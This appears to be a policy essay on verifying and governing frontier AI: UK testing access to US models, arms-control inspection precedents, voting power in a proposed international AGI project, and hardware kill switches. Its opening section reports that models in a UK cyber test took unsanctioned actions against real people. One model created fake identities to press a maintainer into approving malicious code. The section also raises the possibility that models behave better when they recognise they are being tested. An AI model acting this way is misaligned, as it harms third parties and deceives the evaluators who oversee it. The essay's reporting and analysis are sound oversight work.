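The AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones, whose weights their developers keep private. The Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A rival trying to judge whether the United States is about to pull away would want this kind of measurement. But it covers only models that the companies have released, not any that they or the American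 government may be running privately.

The institute made another discovery partly by accident. In July 2026 it was testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute then reviewed 122 runs of the test and found that in 10 of them models had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

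Mythos 5 acted this way in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That leaves one such run among the 79 by other models. In one of the nine, Mythos 5 created fake identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no evidence of real harm from any of the runs. The institute also accepted some of the blame, saying that to some degree "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". The figures therefore show what Mythos 5 may do with internet access and no safeguards, but are a poor guide to how often it would do so in ordinary use. The institute has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

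On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published separate reports on the incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because training had improved or because the models had realised they were being tested. A government with only the company's report would have had only the company's explanation. The institute could not easily settle the matter by testing the models further, since a model that recognises tests may recognise the new ones too. It would need to see how Anthropic trained the models and what was going on inside them.

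These findings show how capable the models are and a little about what their developers trained them to do, which are the first two of the four things a worried government wants to know. They don't show the British government who in the American government uses Mythos 5, or for what.

### Seventeen days without access

In early September 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. This was the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026), *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others at home and abroad.

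On 22 September President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations. The same day, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

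The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is a danger to anyone who has not yet fixed theirs, and a government might well want its own agencies to use it first. A senior official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's record of testing Anthropic's earlier models before release, unless the American reviews of those models had finished in time.

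On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, treated this as a sign of a softer American stance on international AI safety. The next day Narayan told Parliament that Britain had kept its access after talks with the companies and the US government. Some of the talks took place at the UN General Assembly and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. He added that the institute was already testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

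*UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan was "very confident" the testing would continue. But he also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It was longer for Mythos 5.1, with more than a month between the first reports that Anthropic was withholding the model and the reversal. Pre-release testing is especially sensitive to such delays because a company can launch a model in the meantime. The institute can still test the model after launch, but it can no longer warn the developer before the public gets it.

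Since October the British government has begun looking for other ways to check on AI. Narayan told Parliament that the government would explore how Britain's hardware expertise could help verify claims about how companies develop and run AI systems. In mid-November Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned that the institute could no longer take its privileged access for granted. They suggested it put more effort into work that depends less on early access, such as verification research and Inspect, its testing software, which several other national institutes already use.

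### Access by permission

The institute needs the consent of both the company and the American government. In September, a White House request was enough to shut it out, with no new law and apparently no formal order. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, that request was not yet public, so an outsider could not have known whether the company or the government had made the decision. A government that wants its access back has to know which of them to persuade.

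Parliament could require companies to submit their models for testing before selling them in Britain. This would get a reluctant company to comply if it cared enough about British customers, but it would not bind the American government. If that government forbade a company to share a model, the company would have to stay out of the British market or break American law, and would almost certainly stay out. The requirement also would not apply to a national project's best model if the project kept it for the host's own use, because the model would not be sold in Britain.

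Britain's main asset is that its testers are useful to developers, who get an expert examination of their models. The July incident exposed behaviour that Anthropic then spent months investigating. This gives the companies a reason to want the institute back, and perhaps helps explain why the interruption was short. But the advantage may shrink. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to pre-release reviews in the United States, according to Stan, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect more competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. If developers can get equally good testing in the United States, they have less reason to argue with Washington on Britain's behalf.

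The September episode was mostly an embarrassment for Britain, which is an ally, but a frightened rival could read a similar interruption as preparation for a breach. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the host is aggressive. It believes that an aggressive host would suspend observers 90 per cent of the time, and that a restrained host would do so 30 per cent of the time, for ordinary security reasons. After a suspension, it should raise its estimate to 25 per cent. In the earlier example, where the penalty was too small to stop an aggressive host, the rival would rather fight once its estimate passed 20 per cent. A restrained host could therefore provoke a war by suspending observers for ordinary security reasons. It could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on the grounds for a suspension and how long one may last, so that observers could distinguish a routine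 delay from something worse.

Observers may miss a hidden data centre, but they always know when they have lost access. If the founding agreement counted a missed inspection as a breach, *q* for that breach would be 1, and even a modest penalty might deter a host from shutting observers out without good reason. The British arrangement set no penalty, so when access stopped, ministers could only ask for it back.

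## Whether a rival state could be let in

British testers who learn more than intended do the United States little harm, because Britain is an ally. China is a harder case, because it has the most to fear from an American project and so the most reason to want a seat in one. But a Chinese observer could take home a training method that helps China catch up, or a floor plan that helps it attack the data centre. Facts that would reassure China would often also help it in these ways.

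### Why rivals rarely let each other look

Arms races are expensive, yet rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to how much inspections reveal, whereas the usual explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat. They argue that a state can prove it is not cheating by giving inspectors enough access, but refuses because the inspectors would also see things that have nothing to do with cheating, such as the weak points in a base's defences.

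In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Under what they call the transparency requirement, the monitor must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it. Under the security requirement, what the monitor learns must not give it so large a military advantage that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. No agreement can work if deterring cheating requires more openness than the security requirement allows.

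Without the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, the transparency requirement is:

[λ + (1 − λ) × *q*] × S ≥ λ × G − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, *q* is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and *k* is what the effort costs. G is how much more the cheating state gets from success than from discovery. S is the most the monitor can offer for compliance, and the cheating state loses it once the monitor finds out. The monitor also finds out whenever an effort succeeds, because a state with new weapons wants others to know.

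With invented figures of 30 for S, 60 for G and 1 for *k*, *q* must be at least 21 per cent if a secret effort has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, and at least 61 per cent if the chance is 40 per cent. If inspectors who could catch more than half of all secret efforts would also learn enough to make an attack attractive, an agreement would work when the chance of success is 20 per cent but not when it is 40 per cent. This counts against an agreement on AI, where a secret project might get a long way in a few months.

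Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always make an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat. With good enough inspections, the monitor would know about a breach at once and could respond as it would have done without an agreement. In their theory, then, the obstacle to an agreement is whatever else the inspectors would learn, not distrust alone.

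Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing United Nations inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors needed to see it, but it also protected Saddam from assassination. He had reason to fear the inspectors, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

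Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and nobody needed inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, and only inspectors could have checked them. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have seen how low its stocks of war material were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The largest data centres are a little like battleships because other states can see them from space, but what goes on inside them is more like aircraft production, because checking it would probably take inspectors.

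### What a rival could take home from an AI project

Someone who has toured a missile factory still needs a factory to build missiles, whereas an AI training method may fit on a page of notes, and a developer with enough chips could start trying it within days. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that regrets opening up can shut the inspectors out again and be as safe as before. The host of an AI project can't regain its earlier safety this way, because the rival keeps whatever it has copied. The host would have to treat every secret that an observer sees as lost for good, so it would accept less openness than a missile builder would.

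AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the things that are safer to show a rival are also less informative. The article criticises a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect the United States and China to watch each other's AI work and sabotage any project that comes close to dominance. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but they may be a poor guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that needed far less money and infrastructure than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms. A government that wants early warning therefore has to follow algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data, which are also the secrets most worth stealing.

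The article is about spies, but an invited observer would have the same problem, even though they would see more. The sabotage proposal also shows why a host would worry about attack. Observers who know where a data centre gets its power and cooling, and which engineers are indispensable, have much of the information a saboteur would need.

Access to board papers would probably give a rival the least, and access to weights and training records the most. Even letting a rival query the model is risky, because developers can train their own models on another model's answers.

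*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two features of a technology make arms control harder. Inspectors need to see more when they cannot easily tell military uses from civilian ones, and each inspection exposes more when the technology is spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces. AI has both features. The same model can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in a foreign power grid, and the same data centre can support both uses.

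Admitting a rival may do less harm than it seems, for two reasons. AI Frontiers describes security at Western AI companies as "shockingly lax", and if Chinese intelligence already has most of the secrets, an official observer would give it little new information. A leak might also make war less likely, since China would have less to fear from an American lead if it could catch up. But few American governments would give up the lead to reassure others about it.

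### Resident inspectors in Votkinsk and Utah

Rivals have let each other's inspectors live beside their weapons factories. The United States and the Soviet Union did so under the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (U.S. State Department, 1987), in which they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

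From July 1988, American inspectors lived outside the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, near the Urals, and Soviet inspectors lived outside the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant for up to 13 years. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and went on assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar-looking stages, so the Soviet Union might have smuggled out a banned missile in an SS-25's canister.

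The inspectors watched the exits and never entered the factories. Any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile had to leave by a single gate, with one road and one railway line, where the inspectors could measure it and look inside. The Soviet team in Utah "painstakingly inspected every exiting vehicle" of sufficient length, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. At Votkinsk the Americans could have up to eight canisters opened each year. They also had an X-ray machine that, according to Coe and Vaynman, showed whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

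Each side could also visit other declared sites at short notice, 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end, for a total of 185 visits over 13 years.

The United States had originally wanted much more. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, it proposed inspecting almost any missile-related site at any time. But Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in America, and Washington eventually decided it could not accept its own proposal. Soviet political leaders also had to consider what it would be like to be inspected, and they came to suspect that their generals were using secrecy less to hide military strength than to hide waste and incompetence. Both sides settled for a system they knew could miss some violations.

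The United States and the Soviet Union could accept the risk of a few hidden SS-20s because each had thousands of other nuclear weapons, so those missiles would not have changed the balance between them. A single hidden AI project might change the balance between rivals. Coe and Vaynman likewise argue that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a small breach matters less.

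The arrangement gave both countries the same formal rights, but the Soviet inspectors probably learned much less about current production than the Americans did. The United States had no assembly plant comparable to Votkinsk, so the Soviet Union monitored a plant that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. Each country could still send the other's inspectors home if its own were mistreated.

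The two sides also argued about how to operate the inspectors' X-ray machine, and because they had not yet agreed in March 1990, Soviet officials moved missiles out of Votkinsk that month without an X-ray. They resolved the dispute, and inspections under the treaty continued until 2001. The treaty lapsed in August 2019, after the United States withdrew citing Russian noncompliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

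### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1988 the two countries also agreed to a briefer arrangement, the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each would measure one nuclear explosion at the other's test site. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and the Reagan administration said that distant seismometers could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The Soviet team went to Nevada for a test on 17 August, and the American team went to Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, for one on 14 September.

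The Americans preferred to measure the explosion with a cable in a hole roughly ten metres from the bomb. As the shock wave spread through the rock it crushed the cable, and equipment on the surface recorded how quickly the cable grew shorter. Scientists could work out the size of the explosion from this speed and the type of rock. They didn't need to see the bomb, but a cable so close to it might also pick up electrical signals that gave clues to its design. The verification rules that the two countries signed in 1990 therefore provided for devices to block such signals. The 1974 treaty came into force that December.

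The experiment was a good first step because it committed neither side to anything permanent, and neither had to wait more than four weeks for its turn. The United States and China could try something similar with AI. Each could let a few of the other's testers put an agreed set of questions to one model, on the host's premises and under its supervision. They would learn little about the other country's best model, but they would find out which rules each side could accept and what they were likely to disagree about.

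### Showing less

Exchanging observers would work less well for AI than it did for missiles, because the leading country has more to lose. Chinese observers in an American laboratory might see methods months ahead of their own, while American observers in China would find fewer worth copying. The US government would still learn how close China was, which might keep it from racing against a rival it had overestimated.

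Coe and Vaynman suggest having a third party do the monitoring and report only whether the monitored state has complied. A team of Swiss experts, for example, could inspect an American project and tell Beijing nothing else. This removes the trade-off if both sides trust the team, but they have different reasons to doubt it. China might fear that the Swiss would hide a violation under American pressure, and the United States might fear that Chinese intelligence had recruited one of the experts. Even modest doubts matter. Suppose the team would detect 80 per cent of breaches, but Beijing thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it would not report a breach it found. For Beijing, *q* is then only 60 per cent, just under the 61 per cent needed in the faster example above. The Swiss would also learn some of the most valuable secrets in the world, and a neutral country with the experts to do this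 job might have AI ambitions of its own.

An instrument that returns only a yes or no avoids two problems with human inspectors, who have careers to protect and can take notes. But the rival may suspect that the host has rigged an instrument it supplies, and the host may suspect a hidden transmitter in one the rival supplies. The nuclear testing rules of 1990 addressed this by having the visitors bring two identical sets of equipment. The host chose one for the measurement and could examine the other. A visitor who tampered with only one set could not be sure which the host would choose, and tampering with both would leave evidence in the set the host could examine.

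The bigger difficulty is deciding what to verify. Inspectors can determine whether a missile is an SS-20 from physical evidence. For AI, an instrument might show whether the weights in use match the ones that observers tested, or whether a data centre has used more than an agreed amount of computing for training. Both checks would be useful, and neither would reveal a training method. But a limit on computing becomes less effective each time developers learn to do more with the same chips, as DeepSeek did. Beijing also cannot use an instrument to find out whether the American government intends to use its lead against China.

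### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China took first steps in 2026, none of which involves observers. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet does not define what counts as an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Because each government chooses what to disclose, the channel would not reveal anything a government wanted to hide.

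On 10 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the talks have come to what an observer would do. But Chinese officials could learn how Americans test a model without learning what the tests found, so even an observer who reads only board papers might know more.

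Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement would be extremely hard to verify. An observer at a data centre could not tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a machine's. To find out, the observer would have to sit in a military command post, where neither country would want a rival.

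The trade-off between transparency and security only matters once both governments want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals have to be seriously open to an arms control deal before they can work out how to enforce it. Washington's openness has clear limits. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If the United States won't let Chinese companies rent its best chips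 remotely, it is unlikely to invite Chinese officials into the building where it uses them.

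## What a vote or veto decides, and what enforces it

If the United States lets foreign governments into its AI project at all, it will probably start with allies, and those that supply money or chips will want a say in what the project does. How much influence a vote gives them depends on the voting rule and on what they can do if the United States ignores the result.

### Share of votes and share of power

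Under weighted voting, members have different numbers of votes, often in proportion to the money they put in, as at Intelsat. A simple majority is more than half the votes, and a supermajority is a larger share, such as two-thirds. A head-count rule requires the consent of a certain number of members, however many votes each has. A founding agreement can combine these rules, with a simple majority for routine business and a stricter requirement for reserved matters.

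A member's share of the votes can be very different from its power. Suppose three countries have 51, 48 and 1 votes. Under a simple majority, the largest country decides every vote alone, so the country with 48 votes has no more power than the country with 1. If a decision needs 52 votes, the largest country needs the support of one of the others. Either is enough, so the two smaller countries now have some power, and they have it equally.

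The Banzhaf index puts numbers on this. It considers every combination of members that could pass a decision, and calls a member critical to a combination that would fail without it. A member's index is the number of combinations to which it is critical, η, divided by the total of these numbers for all members:

βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

When a decision needs 52 votes, the largest of the three countries can pass it with either of the others or with both. The largest is critical to all three of these combinations and each of the others is critical to one, so their indices are 60, 20 and 20 per cent. Under a simple majority, the indices are 100, 0 and 0 per cent.

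Petróczy (2025) notes in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* that from 1958 to 1972 Luxembourg had a vote but no influence in the council of ministers of what is now the European Union. Luxembourg had one vote, its five partners had two or four each, and a decision needed 12 of the 17. The partners' votes always added up to an even number, so they could never total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have changed the result.

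Petróczy calculates the index for all 191 members of the International Monetary Fund. The United States has 16.49 per cent of the votes. Its index is 23.26 per cent for decisions that need half the votes. For the most important decisions, which need 85 per cent, its index falls to 2.90 per cent, the same as those of Japan and China, which each have about 6 per cent of the votes. Yet the United States is the only member that can block these decisions alone, because the others together have only 83.51 per cent of the votes. The index does not reflect this difference because it treats every combination of members as equally likely. Random combinations rarely reach 85 per cent, and those that do usually reach it so narrowly that they would fail without Japan too. The index can therefore badly understate a veto, though it is good at showing which members have no power.

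### The numbers in MacAskill's plan

MacAskill's plan allocates votes by equity. The United States has 52 per cent, the other eight founders have 15 per cent between them, states in good standing have 10 per cent, and 23 per cent is for sale. For ordinary decisions, the United States therefore has a Banzhaf power index of 100 per cent and everyone else has zero.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. Whether this limits the United States depends on how much of the equity carries voting rights, which the plan leaves unclear. Companies that buy shares get no votes, and states in good standing may not get any either.

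| Who votes | Points of equity voting | Two-thirds of that | US share of the votes | What the US still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 44.7 | 77.6% | Nothing |
| Founders and states in good standing | 77 | 51.3 | 67.5% | Nothing |
| States holding all the equity | 100 | 66.7 | 52% | 14.7 points |

The United States can pass major decisions alone until more than 78 points of equity are voting. If states in good standing have no votes, other governments would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points on sale before the United States needed anyone else's support. If the project raised $1 trillion, those points would cost them over $110 billion. A president who wanted to keep control could encourage companies to buy the shares first.

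If states held and voted all the equity, the United States would need nearly all of the other founders' 15 points to pass a decision. Those founders average 1.9 points each, so a single dissenter could block it unless newer members supplied the missing votes.

A head-count rule is the main limit on the United States. A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States therefore needs the support of five of its eight partners, and any four of them can block a decision. It has only four Five Eyes partners, so it also needs at least one of the four chip-industry founders, which are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Those four can block any major decision if they vote together.

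If only founders vote, 93 combinations of members can pass a major decision under the head-count rule. The United States is critical to all of them, because the others cannot reach two-thirds of the votes without it, and each ally is critical to 35. The American index falls from 100 per cent to about 25 per cent, and each ally's rises from zero to about 9 per cent. The allies are probably weaker than this in practice, because the index is calculated as if they voted independently. Most of them rely on American protection, and Washington has to win over only five.

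The draft treaty that Forethought published with the plan leaves out the head-count rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. If only founders vote, the United States alone could choose the company, release the weights and drop the requirement that the AI not be loyal to a single country. Amending the treaty is also a major decision, so the United States could then abolish the other members' votes. The omission may well be an oversight, but the allies' power over major decisions depends on that rule.

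### What a veto can and cannot stop

A veto can only block action. A Japanese veto could stop the project from releasing a model that writes computer viruses, but it could not make the project release a model that finds the flaws those viruses exploit, pay for another month of safety tests, or give Japanese hospitals access.

A veto also cannot stop a decision that nobody puts to a vote. In MacAskill's plan the founders vote on when to deploy a model, but its list of major decisions does not include starting a training run. A policy tying development to safety measures would need two-thirds of the votes, and after that vote the managers could train a much stronger model without asking the board. They could also use it inside the project for months before anyone proposed to deploy it.

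A veto's value therefore depends heavily on what happens when members cannot agree. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explores this for a proposed security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and block computations that break agreed rules. In the basic scheme, a few major states or groups of states must all sign any change to the rules. If everything is permitted until the members agree to restrict it, the state most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules are, because it can veto each new restriction. If the chips block all large computations until the members agree to allow them, the most cautious state decides.

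Aarne and Petrie would also have each set of rules expire, perhaps after three months, so that every chip has to install the latest version. If the members could not agree on new rules, the chips would lock. A single state could then extract concessions from the others by refusing to sign, so Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the current rules. But they also see a case for keeping this stronger veto, since AI development would then go ahead only with the consent of all the major states.

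Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, so a suspected state cannot block it with its own vote alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would at first make the United States and China the only members of its executive council. The council would have to approve such inspections by consensus, so it seems that either country could block an inspection of itself.

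The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had another solution, which Patell and Guest describe as a partly automatic punishment. Any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would then return unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Russia, for example, could not use its veto to block the sanctions, because Britain or the United States could veto the resolution to keep them lifted.

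Allies could ask for something similar in an AI project. Permission to run the newest model might expire every three months unless six founders renewed it. If the United States had refused to give allies access or pay for safety tests, the allies could withhold renewal until it did.

### Too slow for AI?

AI may advance too quickly for a veto process to keep up. Drafting and approving regulations is slow, and Bostrom compares running an AGI project during rapid progress to a military campaign, which depends on commanders in the field using their judgement. A board of nine governments would have to consult officials in nine capitals, some of whom might not understand the question, and a competitor without a board could catch up in the meantime.

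MacAskill's draft treaty reserves only nine kinds of major decision and lets the United States settle everything else by itself. Some of the nine, such as choosing a company to build the AI, might come up only once, but deployment would come up often because AI companies now release new models every few weeks. Even a security fix produces a slightly different model, and requiring six governments to approve it could leave a dangerous flaw open for days. For deployment, it would make more sense to reserve only the first release of a substantially more capable model.

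An agreement can also limit how long members have to object. If silence counted as consent after two weeks, a government could not hold up a release by accident. To deal with urgency, the draft treaty on superintelligence instead lets some changes to technical definitions and safeguards take effect before the executive council has approved them, but they lapse if the council does not approve them.

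Delay can also be an advantage. MacAskill thinks the ability to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable while AI is rapidly improving itself, and a veto would let cautious members force a pause. A pause would be safest when the project was well ahead, because a less careful competitor close behind might use the time to take the lead.

Keeping the list short leaves allies with no say over other decisions, including military use, which may be what they fear most. A president would be especially reluctant to consult nine governments about military use in a crisis.

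### Whether American law allows a foreign veto

Under the US Constitution, the president nominates senior federal officers and the Senate confirms them. The Supreme Court has held that this Appointments Clause covers anyone who exercises substantial government authority. In 1998 the law professor John Yoo, in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution*, argued that international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention might breach the clause, because they could enter private American plants but were not American officers and did not answer to American voters. A Dutch official who could forbid an American company to release a model would face the same objection, probably a stronger one, since a ban could cost the company far more than an inspection.

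Courts might not accept this argument. Yoo himself quotes a leading scholar's remark that the Supreme Court had never struck down a treaty provision, and complains that the court has arguably stretched the law to avoid doing so. Later in 1998, Congress passed a law to carry out the convention, and international inspectors have since visited American chemical plants, accompanied by American officials. But a court could still hold a treaty void, because the Constitution is superior to treaties, according to Justia's *Constitutional Limitations on the Treaty Power*.

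The form of the veto would probably matter. In MacAskill's plan the international organisation owns the models, so a foreign governor who voted against a release would be helping to decide, like a shareholder, what the organisation did with its own property. This looks safer than letting a foreign official give orders to an American company. Congress could also keep the legal power in American hands by having an American official license each release, but only with the allies' consent. A veto over how the American armed forces used AI would be harder to defend, because the Constitution makes the president their commander-in-chief.

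Even a lawful veto might be difficult to enforce in American courts. Some treaties have no force there until Congress passes a law to implement them. According to the National Constitution Center, the Supreme Court suggested in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that this may be the default unless the treaty clearly indicates otherwise. An ally that wanted to sue the US government over an ignored veto would therefore want both a treaty and a statute.

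A president may also be able to leave the treaty. The first Trump administration withdrew from at least 12 major international agreements, including five treaties that had gone through the Senate, according to *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023). Less formal promises can be even weaker. Britain's wartime veto over the use of the atomic bomb rested on a secret agreement between the British and American leaders and lasted less than five years. The treaty could require long notice, but a year's warning would help allies only if they could act on it, so several proposals would give them some physical control over the project.

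### Data centres abroad and kill switches

MacAskill would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the United States took over the project, the other founders could shut down or seize the machines on their territory. The Americans would still have their half, which might be enough if they already had AGI. The foreign data centres would also hold working copies of the model, which would protect the allies from losing access, but any of them could break the agreement too.

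MacAskill would therefore also give the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches that would shut down the data centres. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the plan, he concedes that the United States might not accept this. He suggests a milder variant, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

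Bostrom's shutdown keys would instead let foreign countries stop American data centres by withholding messages. Suppose nine countries each use a secret digital key to sign a message that they send to the data centres every month. The data centres keep running as long as they receive at least four valid messages. Five countries could withhold theirs without effect, but if six did so, only three messages would arrive and the machines would stop. The allies would not need to get a shutdown signal past American defences.

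However, the machines would be in buildings that the United States controls. If the switch were a separate box on the wall, American engineers could disconnect it in an afternoon. Aarne and Petrie propose sealing the switch in a case with the chip, which would disable itself if anyone opened the case. Inspectors from several countries would watch the factories and take apart one chip in every thousand. If someone added a thousand altered chips to production, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that this technology could still take several years to develop.

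Locks inside the chips could even help a country that broke the agreement. Aarne and Petrie compare the value of keeping an agreement, which they set at 1, with the value of winning an AI race, W. If *r* is the risk that the race ends in catastrophe and *f* is the chance that the first to break the agreement wins, breaking it does not pay as long as

W × (1 − *r*) × *f* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, *f* has to stay below 74 per cent. When an agreement relies on inspections alone, the other side can respond as soon as it detects a breach. But if every chip has a lock, a country that has secretly learned to remove the locks on its own chips gains time while the others work out how to remove theirs. If that head start raised *f* from 60 to 80 per cent, the left side would rise from 0.81 to 1.08, and the country would gain by breaking the agreement.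 It might also shut down the others' chips by refusing to renew their permissions.

Even honest members might misuse a kill switch, for example by threatening to shut down American data centres in a dispute over tariffs. A hacker who stole enough keys could shut them down without any government's approval. The damage would be far worse if hospitals and banks were using the same machines. Requiring more countries to act together reduces these dangers, but it also makes the switch harder to use against a real breach. Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting the harm by applying the strongest veto only to chips used for research and letting other chips go on running existing models.

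They don't expect members to use such powers often. The main purpose is to give countries that are behind in AI something to bargain with, so they can persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology.

### Splitting the key to the weights

MacAskill would also encrypt the model's weights, if technically feasible, so that nobody could read them without the consent of six of the nine founders. He suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing. The project would encrypt the weights with a short key and split the key into nine shares, one for each founder. Any six founders could combine their shares to recover the key, but five shares would reveal nothing about it.

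In a simple case, two shares are enough to recover a secret. Suppose the secret is the number 7. Someone draws a sloping line on a graph that crosses the vertical axis at 7, and gives each holder the position of one point on the line as a share. Two holders can draw a line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. A holder with only one point learns nothing, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six shares, the person making them uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Computers do this with a special arithmetic in which every possible secret remains equally likely until someone has six shares.

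This would protect weights in storage very well. If the United States seized every encrypted copy, it would still need five other founders to read them. But the plan gives each founder an equal share, so six allies could also unlock the weights without the United States, even though they could never outvote it. Washington would probably insist on a second lock that only it could open. There is also a risk of losing the key, since nobody could recover it if four founders lost their shares.

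The protection ends when the project uses the model. A computer needs the actual weights to run it, so the founders must unlock them, and whoever controls the machines may then be able to make a copy. Refusing to unlock the next model would not let the allies take back the last one. Running the model only on sealed chips that decrypt the weights internally would help, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief might need to break into only one such chip to extract a model. If a single chip had been altered, inspectors who examined one in a thousand would have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it.

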